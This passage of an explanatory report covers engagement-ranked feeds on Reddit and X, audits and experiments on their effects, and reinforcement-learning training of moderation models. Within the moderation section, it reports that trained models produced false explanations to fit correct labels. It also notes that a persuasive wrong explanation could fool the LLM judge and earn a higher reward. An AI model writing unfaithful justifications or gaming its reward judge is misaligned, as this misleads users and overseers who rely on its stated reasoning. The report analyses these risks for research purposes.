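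Glenski and Weninger think the site's design explains the difference. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a busy thread one early downvote can hide a comment before anyone can offset the vote. The exact percentages are uncertain because most comments receive no votes and a few receive thousands, which makes averages unstable. Votes cast half an hour or more after a comment was posted generally had less effect.

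Early votes aren't random, so they can bias a system that learns from karma, such as the agent that He and colleagues trained. Random votes would help good and bad comments equally often, and their effects would average out over many threads. Suppose readers would give jokes and explanations 40 karma each without any early votes, and an early upvote adds 25%. If 60% of jokes get one but only 40% of explanations do, jokes will average 46 karma and explanations 44, and the agent will learn to prefer jokes.

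Collecting more data does not correct the bias towards jokes, because early votes favour them in every thread. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset removes the advantage of being posted early, but a later comment may still have a high score partly because its first vote was an upvote.

### The effect of rank on Reddit's politics forum

The effect of a higher position is hard to measure because the qualities that put an item at the top usually affect engagement too. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, worked around this problem for posts in Reddit's main politics forum, where people share and discuss news articles. Reddit published its ranking code until 2017, so Moehring could use each post's votes and age to recalculate the score that determined its position.

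When two neighbouring posts have nearly equal scores, a few votes or minutes decide which comes first, so the posts just ahead should be much like those just behind, apart from their position. Moehring used archived copies of Reddit's pages to compare how many comments each received in the next 20 minutes. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Moehring left out the closest pairs because Reddit slightly altered the vote counts it displayed and the order of those posts was uncertain.

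Moving a post from second place to first increased the number of comments by about 44%, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 90%. Moving from third to second increased it by about 27%, and the effect quickly became small further down the page. A simple comparison of first and second place, without the near-tie method, would have suggested an increase of 144%, but much of that difference reflects the posts themselves rather than their position.

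A higher position in a feed seems to attract comments of every kind. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. Posts nearer the top received more undesired comments, but only in proportion to the overall increase in engagement.

Moehring then asked whether ranking posts to attract comments would steer people towards less credible news. He modelled which articles each active user tends to comment on, combined this with the position effects, and simulated different orders for the same 25 posts. He used ratings from six organisations to class publishers as more or less credible.

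| Order of posts | Comments, compared with Reddit's order | Average share on credible publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's own order | – | 79.0% |
| Random | −11% | 79.0% |
| Most comments, same for everyone | +21% | 79.9% |
| Most comments, personalised | +23% | 79.0% |
| Most comments on credible publishers | +17% | 90.0% |

Ranking for comments did not harm credibility on average, but the average hid losses for many users. The personalised version lowered the share of credible news for 41.3% of users, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. The largest falls were among people who already engaged with less credible publishers. The non-personalised version changed little for anyone, so the harm came from personalisation.

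Compared with the personalised ranking, a compromise ranking raised the average share of credible news by 6.8 percentage points and reduced comments by only 2%. The abstract of a later version, *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media* (Moehring, 2024), gives the same overall conclusion. These results come from simulations of systems that predict reactions, and users might behave differently if Reddit adopted one. The credibility ratings apply to publishers, so they don't measure the quality of the comments beneath an article.

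### New York Times Picks

If a ranking can encourage people to write whatever scores well, rewarding quality might encourage better comments. Wang and Diakopoulos (2021), in *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, looked for this effect in 13.2 million comments from 2007 to 2015. Moderators had given 2.5% of them an "NYT Picks" badge.

There were too many comments to rate by hand, so Wang and Diakopoulos trained a model to estimate how likely moderators were to pick each comment, and used that estimate as the comment's quality score. For 200 comments, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with paid raters' scores. The raters also scored Picks higher on average than other comments (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

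After a first Pick, a commenter's next approved comment tended to have a higher quality score. The improvement was smaller after later Picks and faded with time, but recipients still scored higher than people who had never received one. Recipients also posted more often early in their time on the site. People who had only seen others' Picks tended to write better comments afterwards too, though the difference was smaller.

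The badge may not have caused the improvement, because moderators did not award it at random. Someone whose writing is getting better is more likely to receive a first Pick, and would probably write a better next comment without it. The data also leaves out rejected comments, so it can't show whether some people wrote worse ones after a Pick.

The quality score has a weakness too, because the model's inputs include recommendations and replies. A comment may score higher just because a Pick made its author better known. In a stronger test, moderators would choose twice as many comments as they need and give badges to a random half.

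Evidence on whether votes improve writing is mixed. Wang and Diakopoulos cite a study of news communities in which upvotes did not lead people to write better posts. Goyal and colleagues cite a Reddit study in which positive feedback improved people's later contributions and reduced how often moderators removed them. In either case, people can learn only the qualities that are rewarded, and these differ between Picks and upvotes.

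### When votes are useful for training

Votes are most useful for qualities readers can judge quickly and broadly agree on, such as clarity. They are less useful when a judgement needs expertise or when readers have taken sides. Programmers can run suggested code to see whether it works, but few readers of a political thread will check a claim about tax revenue before voting on it. This may be one reason the reward model trained on StackExchange votes was better than the one trained on Reddit votes.

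Many Reddit comments receive no votes because few people have seen them. A system that treats these comments as failures will learn to avoid late comments and replies deep in a thread, whatever they contain.

Better data collection can partly solve the problem. A platform can hide scores while a comment is new, compare comments that appeared in similar positions, or vary the order as Yahoo did. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier experiment in which random ordering produced the least biased ratings, though it could show people a lot of uninteresting material. Ranking by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences in votes changed the outcome.

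These corrections give a more accurate picture of what voters like, but voters may differ from other readers. By a common rule of thumb, about one user in ten votes or posts. At Der Standard, women make up about 45% of online readers but only 20% of active commenters. If voters are similarly unrepresentative, a system trained on their votes will favour comments they like, even after correcting perfectly for position and early luck.

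## What engagement ranking favours in social media feeds

Social media feeds rank posts by each reader's predicted reactions, whereas comment sections mostly rank by votes already cast. Most platforms keep secret how much each reaction counts. X, formerly Twitter, published its weights in 2023 and again in August 2026, so outsiders can work out what its "For You" feed is optimised for and compare that with the posts people see.

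X's published design predicts users' reactions and adds up the predictions using fixed weights that people at X choose. It does not learn a ranking policy. Research on X is therefore evidence about engagement as an objective, but it does not show how a system trained by reinforcement learning would pursue that objective.

### X's formula and weights

The score of a post for one reader is

S = Σ w·p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

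Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is that reaction's weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the steps before this sum in 2023. The system gathered about 1,500 posts for each visit, roughly half of them from accounts the reader followed. A simple model narrowed the list, and a neural network predicted the reader's reactions to each remaining post. The feed then ordered the posts mainly by S.

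X now makes its predictions with a model based on Grok, its AI chatbot. The final score is still a weighted combination of predictions, as described in xAI's *x algorithm*, the code's documentation. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, X now predicts about sixty things for each post, including how many seconds the reader will spend looking at it.

Four of the weights are available for both years:

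| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

Li and Gao give the first three weights for 2023, and helloai gives the fourth in *x just open sourced its algorithm*. The 2026 figures come from Business Today. Li and Gao also report the cut in the reply weight.

In 2023, X strongly favoured back-and-forth exchanges, giving a weight of 75 to a reply that drew a response from the post's author. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists another large weight, 12, for posts that lead readers to click through to a profile. In August 2026, the largest positive weight in Business Today's list was 20, for sharing a post by copying its link. Quote posts and shares by direct message had a weight of 5, the same as replies. Muting had a weight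 of about −59, "not interested" −43 and blocking −31. Accounts of the release differ on the weight for following the author, which is 8 according to Business Today and 4 according to The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026).

The Space Lab points out that X multiplies each weight by the probability of the reaction, so it does not simply count a copied link as forty likes. Most people who see a post never copy its link, and a reaction that rare needs a large weight to affect the order of posts. A 0.1% chance that a reader will copy the link adds 0.02 to the score, as much as a 4% chance of a like.

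Suppose X has to choose between post A, which the reader is more likely to like, and post B, which the reader is more likely to answer:

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score in 2023 | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.14 | 0.095 |
| B | 2% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.42 | 0.165 |

With the 2023 weights, B scores three times as much as A, and nearly all of B's score comes from the chance of a reply. With the 2026 weights, B's lead is smaller but still clear. B ranks first whenever the reply weight is above 2.2, so X would have to cut the reply weight again, by more than half, before A came first.

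The negative weights can reverse this. B's lead in 2026 is 0.07, which disappears if the reader is 3 in 10,000 more likely to report B than A, or 16 in 10,000 more likely to mark it "not interested". A post that makes people argue will therefore do well unless it offends them enough to be reported. X also seems to have become less tolerant of offence, since one report cancelled about 27 replies in 2023 and cancels about 47 in 2026. The protection this gives depends on how accurately X can predict something that happens a few times in 10,000 views.

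### Reading time and undisclosed parts of the system

Outsiders can't reconstruct anyone's feed from the weights alone, because they would need Twitter's trained models to calculate the probabilities that go into the formula. Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that Twitter could not release those models in 2023 without violating users' privacy.

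In 2023, the code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warns that this does not mean two to four times the audience, because the effect depends on which other tweets compete for the same place and how readers react. In the example above, doubling A's 2026 score would put it ahead of B, but doubling B's would leave the order unchanged.

In August 2026 X released 10 to 15 times as much code as before, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers could use the information.

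X also changes the system often. In 2023, it had already updated the weights once by the time Narayanan wrote about them. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, outlined two further changes: a better prediction of how long people will look at a post, and a model that searches for posts they are likely to read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not said how much either will count or whether every user has them yet.

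Ranking by completion and ranking by time spent could favour different posts. Suppose nine in ten readers finish a short post that takes 20 seconds, while only two in ten finish a thread that takes three minutes, and the thread's other readers give up after a minute. The short post ranks higher on completion, but the thread ranks higher on time spent because its readers average 84 seconds.

In 2023, Narayanan was pleased that Twitter did not appear to predict whether readers would pause on a tweet while scrolling. He thought optimising for such involuntary reactions would promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". X has since taken an interest in viewing time, which brings it closer to the target Yahoo used for comments and raises the same doubts.

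### Comparing ranked feeds with followed accounts

A feed full of angry posts may simply reflect whom the reader follows. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had suspected the site's recommendations of leading them there. Audits of X therefore compare each person's ranked feed with recent posts from the accounts they follow. Amplification is how much more often a type of content appears in the ranked feed than among those recent posts.

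Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed without showing them to the person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order, for the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

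The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, and the reader would prefer it about 45% of the time. So the ranked feed's political tweets were much angrier, but readers' dislike of them was fairly mild.

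Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and expressed more hostility towards the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents than after reading those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues found that readers of Twitter's ranked feed felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had reasoned that tests of user retention would favour rankings that leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. The result bears on the argument that platforms will protect readers because they want them to return. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the feed could score well on the company's measures while showing readers political tweets they would rather not have seen.

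Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

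These results have limits. Half of the twenty tweets came from Twitter's engagement ranking, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. A real platform would have far more to choose from. The study also looked at feeds at only one point in time, so it can't show how a feed changes as the ranking algorithm learns from a user.

### An audit by AI agents

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the volunteers with software. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. A language model controlled each account, acting as one of 14 imaginary people based on census data and a survey of political types. It could like each post, follow the author, read the replies or do nothing. The accounts were shown more than 200,000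 posts.

The ranked feed contained more political, toxic and polarising content than the chronological feed. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts.

Using software let the researchers change one fact about an account while keeping its behaviour the same. Each imaginary person had 80 accounts, divided at random into a standard group and three groups that differed in age, gender or location. On average, these differences had almost no effect on the feed. They did affect the feeds of particular imaginary people, but in different directions, so an audit that looked only at averages would have missed these effects. Significant effects were about twice as common as chance would predict.

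Morosini and colleagues argue that quirks of the language model cancel out when accounts with the same description are compared. That holds for age, gender and location, but less well for their findings about politics and toxicity, because X learned from the accounts' likes and follows. If the model liked more partisan posts than a real conservative or progressive would, X would have shown it more of them. The timing matters too, since right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular in the weeks after a Republican victory.

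### Users' values and the posts X amplifies

An angry post can still express something the reader believes in. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether X promotes posts that fit the reader's own values.

The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. Because they studied only posts from followed accounts, their results can't be due to X inserting posts from strangers.

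They compared each person's ranking of the values with a ranking by how common the values were in posts from accounts the person followed, and with a ranking by how much X amplified them. The correlation they used is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.302 for followed accounts, so people had chosen accounts that roughly suited them. It was −0.150 for X's amplification, so from the posts available, X tended to favour those that expressed values the person cared less about.

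A correlation of −0.150 is weak, and it describes the direction of X's influence on the feed, not the whole feed. If the accounts a person follows post mostly about things the person values, X could shift the mix slightly away from those things and still leave a feed that suits the person fairly well.

The correlation was much more negative for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a second study, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. X amplified the values of following rules, the security of society, and tradition the most, and made posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature less likely to appear. This pattern alone would suit many conservatives better than many progressives.

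Replies may help explain why a system that learns from people's reactions would promote values they care less about. Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did during the day after the extension collected their feeds. Participants tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies showed little relationship to their values, with correlations of −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans.

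Stanford HAI's public summary of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But in the paper, this could only apply to replies, which made up 6.8% of reactions.

Even so, rare replies could have a large effect on ranking. Out of 1,000 reactions, 68 would be replies. With the 2023 weights, those replies would contribute 918 points, while the other 932 reactions would contribute between 466 points (if all were likes) and 932 (if all were reposts). Replies would then supply about half to two-thirds of the total, despite being less than 7% of the reactions. With the 2026 reply weight, their share would fall to between 27% and 42%.

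Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which a Democrat argues with a post that offends their values, X counts the reply as interest, and the feed shows them more posts of the same kind. Republicans may be less affected because more of the popular posts on X express values they share.

The evidence for this loop is much weaker than the evidence that X favours posts that fit people's values badly. The data on reactions covers 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The study is also observational. X may simply favour posts that are popular overall, and Epstein and colleagues found that the most popular posts on X fitted Republicans' values better. That could produce the gap between the parties even if Democrats never replied to posts.

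The audit by Morosini and colleagues adds to this doubt. The audit's accounts never replied to posts, yet their feeds still contained extra toxic and political content. Their own arguments can't have caused this, though X may have learned from other people's replies.

A new study could test this explanation. Epstein and colleagues collected their data in 2024, before X published the lower reply weight. If replies caused the mismatch, it should now be smaller, unless X's other changes have had the opposite effect.

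*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) suggests that engagement and stated values may often be largely unrelated. Participants reordered their X feeds according to values they chose, and the new order had no correlation with X's original order.

### Likes, replies and low-credibility news

Li and Gao examine another possible harm, the spread of misinformation, which they blame more on the addition in the formula than on any particular weight. When a system adds up reactions, enough of one kind can make up for the absence of another, which they call engagement fungibility. With the 2026 weights, ten percentage points of predicted likes add as much to the score as one point of predicted replies, compared with 27 points of predicted likes under the 2023 weights.

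A post C with a 40% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a repost and only a 0.1% chance of a reply has a 2026 score of 0.305, nearly twice B's. Li and Gao regard likes and reposts as quick reactions that require no reading, and replies and quote posts as slower ones that require some thought. On their view, almost all of C's score comes from reactions that require no reading.

Misinformation might benefit from engagement ranking because people often share it in haste. Li and Gao classified posts about the 2024 US election by the credibility of the site each post linked to. Among posts with the same total number of reactions, replies made up 33.0% of the reactions to low-credibility posts and 46.4% of those to high-credibility ones.

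On these figures, X's formula favours credible posts over low-credibility ones with equal engagement, because replies carry more weight than likes or reposts and make up a larger share of the engagement with credible posts. Counting only likes, reposts and replies, the credible posts would score about a third higher with the 2023 weights and about a quarter higher with the 2026 weights, so cutting the reply weight may have reduced the advantage of credible sources. Li and Gao claim only that low-credibility posts get more exposure than they would if the system required thoughtful reactions.

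Li and Gao tested alternatives by rebuilding the 2023 algorithm and running it in a simulation adjusted to match the election posts. Changing the weights barely reduced the gap in exposure between low-credibility and credible posts, and sometimes widened it. Their "reflective-threshold gate", which reduces a post's score unless the system predicts enough replies and quote posts, worked better. In the simulation, it moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing total engagement or the exposure of mainstream posts. The result held in 46 variations of the test.

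A simple version of the gate might halve the score of any post with less than a 1% combined chance of a reply or quote post. If none of the three posts is likely to attract quote posts, C's score falls from 0.305 to 0.153, just below B's 0.165. Under this rule, no number of likes can fully replace replies.

The simulation can't show that the gate would work on X itself. Li and Gao had to train their own predictors because X has not released the originals. They also judged each post's credibility by the site it linked to, which would misclassify false claims on reputable sites and true claims on disreputable ones. People would also adapt to a gate. Someone who wants a wide audience could end every post with a question or an insult to draw replies.

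### Thoughtful and hostile replies

Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, but Epstein and colleagues found that people often replied to posts that clashed with their values. If both are right, a gate that requires replies could reduce misinformation while making feeds more confrontational.

For example, the simple gate would halve the score of post A, which people like but seldom answer, and leave post B's unchanged, so B's lead would grow from 0.07 to about 0.12. This would improve the ranking if B is a careful article that starts a discussion, but not if it is an insult that draws angry replies.

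The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A reputable newspaper's report about a politician will attract angry replies from people who dislike that politician, and those replies still take effort to write. Li and Gao would count the report as a credible post that draws thoughtful reactions, while Epstein and colleagues might count it as a post that clashes with the values of the people who reply.

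Sweeping claims at the Guardian drew disapproving replies, which is also a reason for caution about treating engagement as approval. Quote posts are also ambiguous, since people use them both to recommend a post and to mock it.

A platform could train one model to predict friendly or informative replies and another to predict hostile ones, and give the two predictions different weights. This would cost more and require a definition of hostility, but the formula would no longer count a correction, a thank-you and a threat as the same event. Neither study tested such a system.

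### Experiments that switch people's feeds

Audits show what a feed contains, but researchers have to give similar people different feeds and compare those people afterwards to find out whether a feed changes them.

The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Milli and colleagues report that Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some users to chronological feeds and, between two weeks and three months later, measured how warmly people felt towards each political party. The switch had no significant effect on polarisation. Li and Gao mention another Facebook experiment, which showed people less from like-minded sources and also found no measurable change in their attitudes.

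A newer experiment on X with nearly 5,000 users found a different result, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). The researchers, who worked without X's cooperation, turned the ranked feed on for some people who had been using the chronological one, and off for some who had been using the ranked one. Turning it on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the effect lasted even after people went back to a chronological feed.

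The lasting effect may help to reconcile the two results. Suppose a ranked feed moves people's opinions by two points and the change is permanent. An experiment that turns the feed on for new users will find a two-point change. An experiment that turns it off for long-time users will find no change, because their opinions have already moved and won't move back. The Facebook and Instagram test was of the second kind. One reason a change could last is that someone who discovers an account in the ranked feed and follows it will keep seeing its posts in the chronological feed.

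Other possible explanations are that Facebook and X have different users and posts, and that the two tests measured different outcomes. One measured whether people felt colder towards the other party, and the other measured whether they adopted more conservative opinions. Both tests could also miss an effect on what people write, as platforms' own trials of new rankings can.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* notes that the X experiment lasted only seven weeks, in the summer of 2023, and may not apply to other platforms. One commentator there suggests that a platform owner's preferences may affect how its feed influences people, so it is hard to say how much of the conservative shift came from ranking by engagement. But Li and Gao cite research showing that Twitter's ranked feed already amplified right-leaning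 politics before Musk bought the company in October 2022, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

Switching an entire feed changes many things at once, such as how recent the posts are, how many come from strangers and how angry they are. A separate experiment on X changed only the position of posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or anti-democratic attitudes. As the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain, people felt colder towards their political opponents when they saw more of these posts and warmer when they saw fewer. The difference was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100.

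## Training moderation models with reinforcement learning

A ranker like Yahoo's is rewarded for reading time, with at most a penalty for toxicity. A moderation model is instead rewarded for reaching the right verdict, usually the one a trained reviewer reached under a written policy. It should remove comments that break the rules and keep those that follow them, regardless of popularity.

Training a moderation model on posts that reviewers have already labelled avoids some of the problems with popularity scores. The model can't raise its reward by starting arguments, because its decision on one post doesn't affect the next. But a reviewer's label is still a proxy for whether a post breaks the policy, since reviewers make mistakes and the policy itself may be unclear.

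### One training step

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how they trained language models at Meta to decide whether content violates a policy. They used small open models from the Qwen family, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One training step works like this:

1. The model receives instructions, the policy and the post, sometimes with account details such as the user's name, stated country and recent posts.
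2. It works through the policy in writing and ends with a verdict in a fixed format.
3. It repeats this several times for the same post, with some randomness, so the attempts can differ.
4. The training software scores each attempt.
5. The software then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly the model moves towards or away from it, is

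advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a reviewer labelled a post a violation, and three of the model's four attempts give the same label. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

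This may explain why Liu and colleagues needed so few examples on one task. They had a model classify each of 677 training posts six times, and its answers varied on only 61. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, against 0.87 for all 677. (F1 is high only if a model catches most violations and rarely flags acceptable posts.) They also conclude that posts the model always gets wrong do more harm than good, but their evidence for this is weak, since removing only those posts lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.86.

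*BLM-Guard* (2026), which describes a model for moderating video advertisements, takes the opposite approach and seeks out examples that the model fails every time. Its reward also includes a critique based on written principles, so two attempts with the same wrong verdict can still earn different scores.

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasoning

At first, Liu and colleagues rewarded the model only for its final verdict. During training, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often to just "true" or "false", because nothing in the reward favoured keeping them. Accuracy soon stopped improving.

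As the explanations shrank, the model also seemed to make fewer factual errors in the researchers' checks, but only because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that can be wrong. When the team trained a model on worked examples before applying reinforcement learning, the explanations kept their structure but contained more false statements, which the model had produced to fit the correct label. A platform that sent such an explanation to a user would be giving a plausible reason that its own policy might not support.

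To counter this, Liu and colleagues combined four rewards with equal weights:

reward = ¼ (accuracy + format + length + reasoning)

Software can check the first three, because they depend on the label, the layout and the word count. Another language model or a human annotator judges the fourth, which is whether the reasoning applies the policy properly. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge checks whether the reasoning compares the two profile pictures correctly.

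The table shows the results on the first of three tasks. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, and recall is the share of violating posts that the model flags.

| Reward | Qwen 3 8B: precision | Qwen 3 8B: recall | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B: precision | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 43% | 58% | 46% | 49% |
| Adding length | 41% | 61% | 45% | 67% |
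| Adding reasoning | 54% | 71% | 54% | 69% |

Rewarding the reasoning improved both measures for both models, although the margins of error overlap. But nearly half of the posts that the best versions flagged were false positives.

The combined reward also creates a new weakness because it depends heavily on the judge. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a correct verdict with no explanation scores 0.5, while a wrong verdict with a long, persuasive explanation can score 0.75 if it misleads the judge. Liu and colleagues do not report this happening.

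### Labels, accuracy and tuning

Expert labels are slow to produce. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend about two months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Reinforcement learning needs fewer labels. Models trained with it on a few hundred examples often matched supervised models trained on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer examples, with the higher figure coming from the 61-post experiment.

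On the second task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct verdicts from 72% to 82%. Liu and colleagues think the training mostly made the model choose more consistently among answers it could already produce, which would also explain why a few hundred examples are enough.

The method's accuracy is hard to summarise in one figure. On the first task, the best F1 score is 0.61 in the comparison of rewards but 0.88 in the experiment with fewer posts. Results also depend heavily on training settings. At a threshold where 90% of flags were correct, a model trained on batches of 128 caught 18% of violations, while one trained on batches of 1,024 caught 81%. A forum with a small technical team might not find the right settings.

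Meta also did not disclose what the three tasks were. The tasks use real data from Meta's products, but at least one seems to concern profiles, so the results may not apply to comments in a heated thread.

### The cost of each kind of error

A reward for accuracy treats two mistakes as equally bad: removing an innocent post and missing a violation. A platform may not see them that way. Let W be the cost of a wrong removal, M the cost of a missed violation, and p the probability that a post breaks the rules. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × M. Removal is therefore the better choice when

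p > W / (W + M)

If the penalty is 4 for a wrong removal and 1 for a missed violation, the model should remove a post only when the estimated probability of a violation is above 80%. If the penalties are swapped, the threshold falls to 20%.

Whether a model should remove a comment with a 60% chance of breaking the rules depends on the penalty for each kind of error. If the penalty is 4 for wrongly removing a comment and 1 for wrongly leaving one up, the average penalty is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for removing it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for leaving it up, so the comment should stay. If the two penalties are swapped, the averages are 0.4 for removing it and 2.4 for leaving it up, so it should be removed. Rewarding accuracy alone still involves a choice of penalties, because it weights both errors equally and so sets the threshold for removal at 50%.

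Designers can build how serious each kind of mistake is into the reward, or train for accuracy and set the threshold afterwards. The second option is easier to change, and a platform could act on threats at 20% confidence and rudeness at 80%. But it works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely a comment is to break the rules. Liu and colleagues found that their models' confidence clustered near 0% and 100%, because the models had usually reached an answer in their written reasoning before giving a verdict. Moving the threshold from 80% to 20% has no effect if every score is either 2% or 98%.

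They tried two remedies. One averages the model's confidence over several separate attempts. The other has the model give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the evidence, and then give a final verdict. On the third task, the second method raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%, again with 90% of flags correct.

### Dialect, satire and political speech

A high threshold protects unusual speech only if the model's confidence is accurate for that kind of speech. Suppose a model is 90% confident that two groups of comments should be removed. It is right about 90% of those in standard English but only 60% of those in a minority dialect, because the reviewers who labelled its training data mistook ordinary expressions for insults. An 80% threshold removes both groups, and four in ten of the removals in dialect are wrong. If only 2% of comments are in that dialect, the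 model's overall accuracy will barely reveal the problem. More training won't fix it, because the reward comes from the same mistaken labels.

Satire is difficult to moderate because it often repeats the words it mocks. Reviewers' own opinions may affect how they label political speech, and wrongly removing it also deprives other people of an argument they might want to hear. That is a reason to penalise wrong removals more heavily in political threads, and so to set a higher threshold for removal there.

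Liu and colleagues do not break down their errors by dialect, satire or political content. The closest evidence comes from *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on a different task, recognising comments that a community values. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, half with scores in the top 5% for their community and half from the bottom 70%.

With simple prompts, general-purpose language models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often treated swearing as unprofessional, short jokes as lacking effort and in-jokes as irrelevant. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. An automatic toxicity score was no better than chance at separating valued comments from the rest, so deleting comments that looked toxic would also remove many that the community valued.

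The 80% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The models were prompted to judge whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were, so a model that applied that 5% rate would answer no far too often. The models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and newer ones may understand jokes better. Still, much smaller models did better after training on examples from the communities, so part of what GPT-4o lacked was knowledge of those communities.

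### Learning a community's norms

If communities value different things, each could have its own moderation model. Goyal and colleagues favour this approach and conclude that a comment's value depends on context. Their results support adding context more strongly than training separate models. They measured how often a model scores a valued comment above an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. The best type of model reached 74% when they trained one per community and 73% when they trained a single model on all 15 communities. Giving a small model the comment being replied to and a description of the community raised its result from 65% to 71%.

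Upvotes are a doubtful training target for moderation because they bring popularity back into the reward. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) asked Reddit moderators what they would reward instead. The researchers built a browser extension that predicts how well a community will receive each post and lets moderators highlight good posts or explain publicly why they are good. Five moderators tried it on copies of posts from their own communities.

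The moderators used the predictions to narrow down the posts but relied on their own judgement to choose which to reward. Of the 13 posts they wanted to reward, the software had labelled four "undesirable" or "highly undesirable". One moderator thought votes favoured material that people can take in quickly over good posts that need more time. Another use was to find posts with a high predicted score but few votes, which might be good work that people had overlooked.

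Three of the five participants suggested training the model on moderators' decisions about which posts to highlight or remove. That would bring the reward closer to what the people running a community want, but it could also make a small group's tastes look like everyone's. The researchers contacted teams with more than 2,000 moderators but recruited only five participants, who may have been unusually keen on rewarding good posts.

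### Changing policies and disagreeing reviewers

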